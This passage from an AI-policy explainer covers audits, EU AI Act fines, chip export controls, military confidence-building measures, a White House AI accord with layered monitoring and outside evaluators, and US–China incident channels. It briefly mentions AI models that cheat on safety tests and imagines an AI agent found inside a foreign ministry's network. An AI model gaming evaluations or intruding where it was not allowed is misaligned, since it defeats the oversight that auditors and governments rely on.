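Audits can find carelessness before it causes harm, whereas courts usually act afterward. They also give customers and investors something to check, so a careful developer is more likely to be rewarded. Illinois Senate Bill 315 centers on required audits of this kind. The European Union (EU) relies more on a regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order developers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

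For a company with $50 billion in sales, the full fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. If obeying the rules causes a delay that costs the company $300 million, it does better to obey if it thinks the chance of the full fine for disobeying is above 20%. The powers to impose these fines are too new for us to know whether developers think the chance is that high.

An audit is worth little if the auditor depends on the company's goodwill. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two other economists ran an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work with repeat measurements. Those auditors reported pollution far more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than the safety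 of a model, especially one that cheats on tests, so auditors of AI will need both independence and better methods.

### Limiting who has the option

Suppose the government licenses only seven of the ten firms to use the email tool. The group's total loss falls from $16 million to $11.2 million, but the seven licensed firms gain $0.5 million each while the other three lose $4.9 million each. Developers that restrict their best hacking tools to selected defenders face a similar problem with everyone they leave out.

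Export controls apply such limits to states. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), the United States tightened its rules on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, though companies based in the US are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A Malaysian firm that wants the chips for a hospital system therefore faces a licensing requirement that an American firm operating nearby doesn't.

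These controls can delay a developer. If the computation needed for a fixed capability halves every year, a developer with a quarter of the chips it wanted reaches that capability two years late. In the earlier example of preventive war, state A attacked if B's yearly chance of getting a new weapon was above about 22%. Controls that cut the chance from 30% to 15% would remove A's reason to attack. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the controls do much less to stop a country from using an open-weight model that someone else has trained. The November rule also suggests that earlier controls had left a gap, since companies that couldn't buy the chips could rent them abroad.

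*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) examines when a leading country gains by withholding technology. In the paper's model, the technology makes a country better at producing consumer goods and weapons, and each country then divides its resources between them. If peace holds, each keeps the consumer goods it produced. If conflict breaks out, they fight over all the consumer goods, and each wins a share equal to its share of the weapons.

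Their equations show how much a block can cost. Suppose the chance of conflict is 50%, and that at current technology the leader can produce 100 units and the laggard 5. A transfer that raised the laggard to 50 would have these effects:

| | Leader's expected consumption | Laggard's expected consumption | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader blocks the transfer | 75.1 | 13.7 | 88.8 |
| Leader allows it | 68.8 | 43.8 | 112.5 |

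The leader blocks the transfer because the laggard would use much of its new capacity to arm. Blocking it leaves the leader 6 units better off and the laggard 30 units worse off. Camacho and colleagues call the result a "low-technology trap", because starting far behind keeps the laggard behind. If the laggard had started at 20 instead of 5, the same transfer would have raised the leader's consumption from 65 to 68.8. Camacho and colleagues also studied patents filed across borders between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a sign of conflict. As the model predicts, fewer patents flowed from leaders to laggards where there was conflict, where the gap was wide and where the laggard was less able to absorb new technology.

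By this reasoning, a leader has less to gain from blocking a rival months behind than from blocking one decades behind. But the model leaves out first strikes, accidents and misuse by criminals, and a government may restrict chips for any of those reasons. It also covers only one period, so it leaves out retaliation by the laggard, which is an option for China. Its commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the November rule and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics.

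### Reassuring a military rival

Armed forces can also try to change what a rival believes through confidence-building measures, which are steps that reduce the risk of a war nobody wanted. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists four common kinds: sharing information, allowing inspections, agreeing on rules for military operations, and limiting how ready forces are to fight. These measures are less formal than arms control and require little trust between the two sides, only a shared interest in avoiding accidents.

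In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sets out shared norms. Neither commitment changes what a state would gain by breaking it. They can still help where each state already wants to keep people in charge and worries mainly that the other won't. But outsiders can't see whether a person or a program is making a decision, so each state is reassured only if it trusts the other's word.

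Horowitz notes that the insecure states most tempted to automate their nuclear forces may also be the least willing to sign a declaration against it. Protecting such a state's missiles might do more to dissuade it from automating than a declaration would.

Horowitz also suggests an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under that agreement, the two navies notified each other and shared information so that neither would mistake an ordinary movement for an attack. He judges that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". Under a version for AI, armed forces would tell one another about the autonomous systems they deploy, at least in peacetime.

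Sharing safety information with a rival could reveal a weakness or help the rival build better systems. Ideally, states would share something that makes weapons safer without making them more effective, as code locks on nuclear weapons do. Horowitz admits that nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent would be.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor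 or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees all of this.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it would pay no fine, but it might lose customers or prompt a new law. California's suit calls OpenAI's statements about safety deceptive, so a developer that signs the accord and ignores it may also be giving a prosecutor evidence. No court has yet decided whether breaking the accord would have legal consequences.

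Outsiders will be able to verify that a company has hired an auditor, but little about how good the audit is. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. The auditor's reports go to the company's board. If developers are careless mainly because they fear that their rivals are, they need to see their rivals' reports, and the accord doesn't give them access.

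There has been some progress since October. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators will see unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems as their work requires, and public reports are to follow, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The article also reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the accord. If the evaluators can publish unwelcome findings, the agreements are better than the accord's minimum, because rivals and customers can read those findings.

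On 3 December officials met the signatories and announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same January date. These deadlines make a missed promise easier to see but add no penalty for it, and the published commitments don't limit how quickly a company may train or release a model. The accord might help careful companies prove that they are careful, but it barely changes what companies gain by hurrying.

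### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which agree on these points. The Americans said the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese said in November.

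Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would advance when the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month. He said they aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In its account of the meeting on 19 November, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

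The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable for the dialogue, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher's list of the declaration's main points in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) does not include AI.

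None of this changes what either country gains by moving faster, and the new chip rule took effect on the day of the summit. If the two governments are in a trap, the dialogue won't get them out of it. The incident channel could still be valuable, because it deals with a narrower problem where both governments want the same thing.

Suppose Chinese officials find an American company's AI agent inside a ministry's network and think there is a 30% chance that Washington sent it. Washington calls to say that nobody sent it. If a guilty government would be just as likely as an innocent one to make that call, the estimate should stay at 30%. If Washington also hands over the company's records and has the agent shut down, and a guilty government would be only a third as likely as an innocent one to do this, the estimate should fall to about 13%. So a telephone line alone is of limited use. The two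 governments would also have to agree beforehand on what evidence they will share, and companies would have to keep records good enough to provide it.

### Could the remedies make things worse?

Rules meant to restrain leading AI developers can protect them from smaller competitors. A $5 million audit costs 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in sales, but half of revenue for a start-up with $10 million. Like Schelling's would-be monopolists, leading firms may therefore welcome an audit requirement.

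The best response is to make the burden grow with the risk. The EU's heaviest duties apply by default only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, which few start-ups can afford, and its largest fines rise with turnover. Other remedies weaken the leaders. For example, batch auctions would hurt the six firms that win most of the London trading races. But as costs fall, a size threshold becomes less reliable, so the rules have to depend on what a model can do, and some small firms will have to pay for audits.

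A second worry is that a country or company that restrains itself gives the advantage to a less careful one. In the ten-firm example, firms gain by holding back together only if at least eight do so. When the harm is this large, a charge therefore needs to cover nearly all firms, though not every one.

Governments can widen a rule's reach by applying it to everyone who sells in their market. A Chinese or American developer has to follow the EU's rules to offer its model in Europe, so obeying them doesn't put a European developer at a disadvantage there. This works for commercial products, but not for a foreign army's software or a model that a government uses only at home. In those cases, holding back can still put a country at a disadvantage unless its rival also agrees to hold back.

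Regulators may also be wrong about the harm. Suppose each user of the email tool does only $0.3 million of harm to each other firm instead of $0.7 million. Each of the ten firms then gains $2 million a year when they all use the tool, so a charge that stops them using it costs them $20 million a year in total. If the harm is $0.7 million, not imposing the charge costs them $16 million a year. A regulator that can't find out more should impose the charge only if it is at least 56% sure that the harm is $0.7 million.

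A regulator can often find out more before it decides. Incident reports and audits cost less than stopping an activity, and they show whether a stronger rule is needed. A government can also lower a charge that proves too high. Liability doesn't require a forecast, because a court can look at what happened. These are good reasons to start with measures that produce information, as long as people can recover from the mistakes. If the possible harm is a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, waiting for proof could do far more harm than a few years of unnecessary caution, so the regulator should act well before it is 56% sure.
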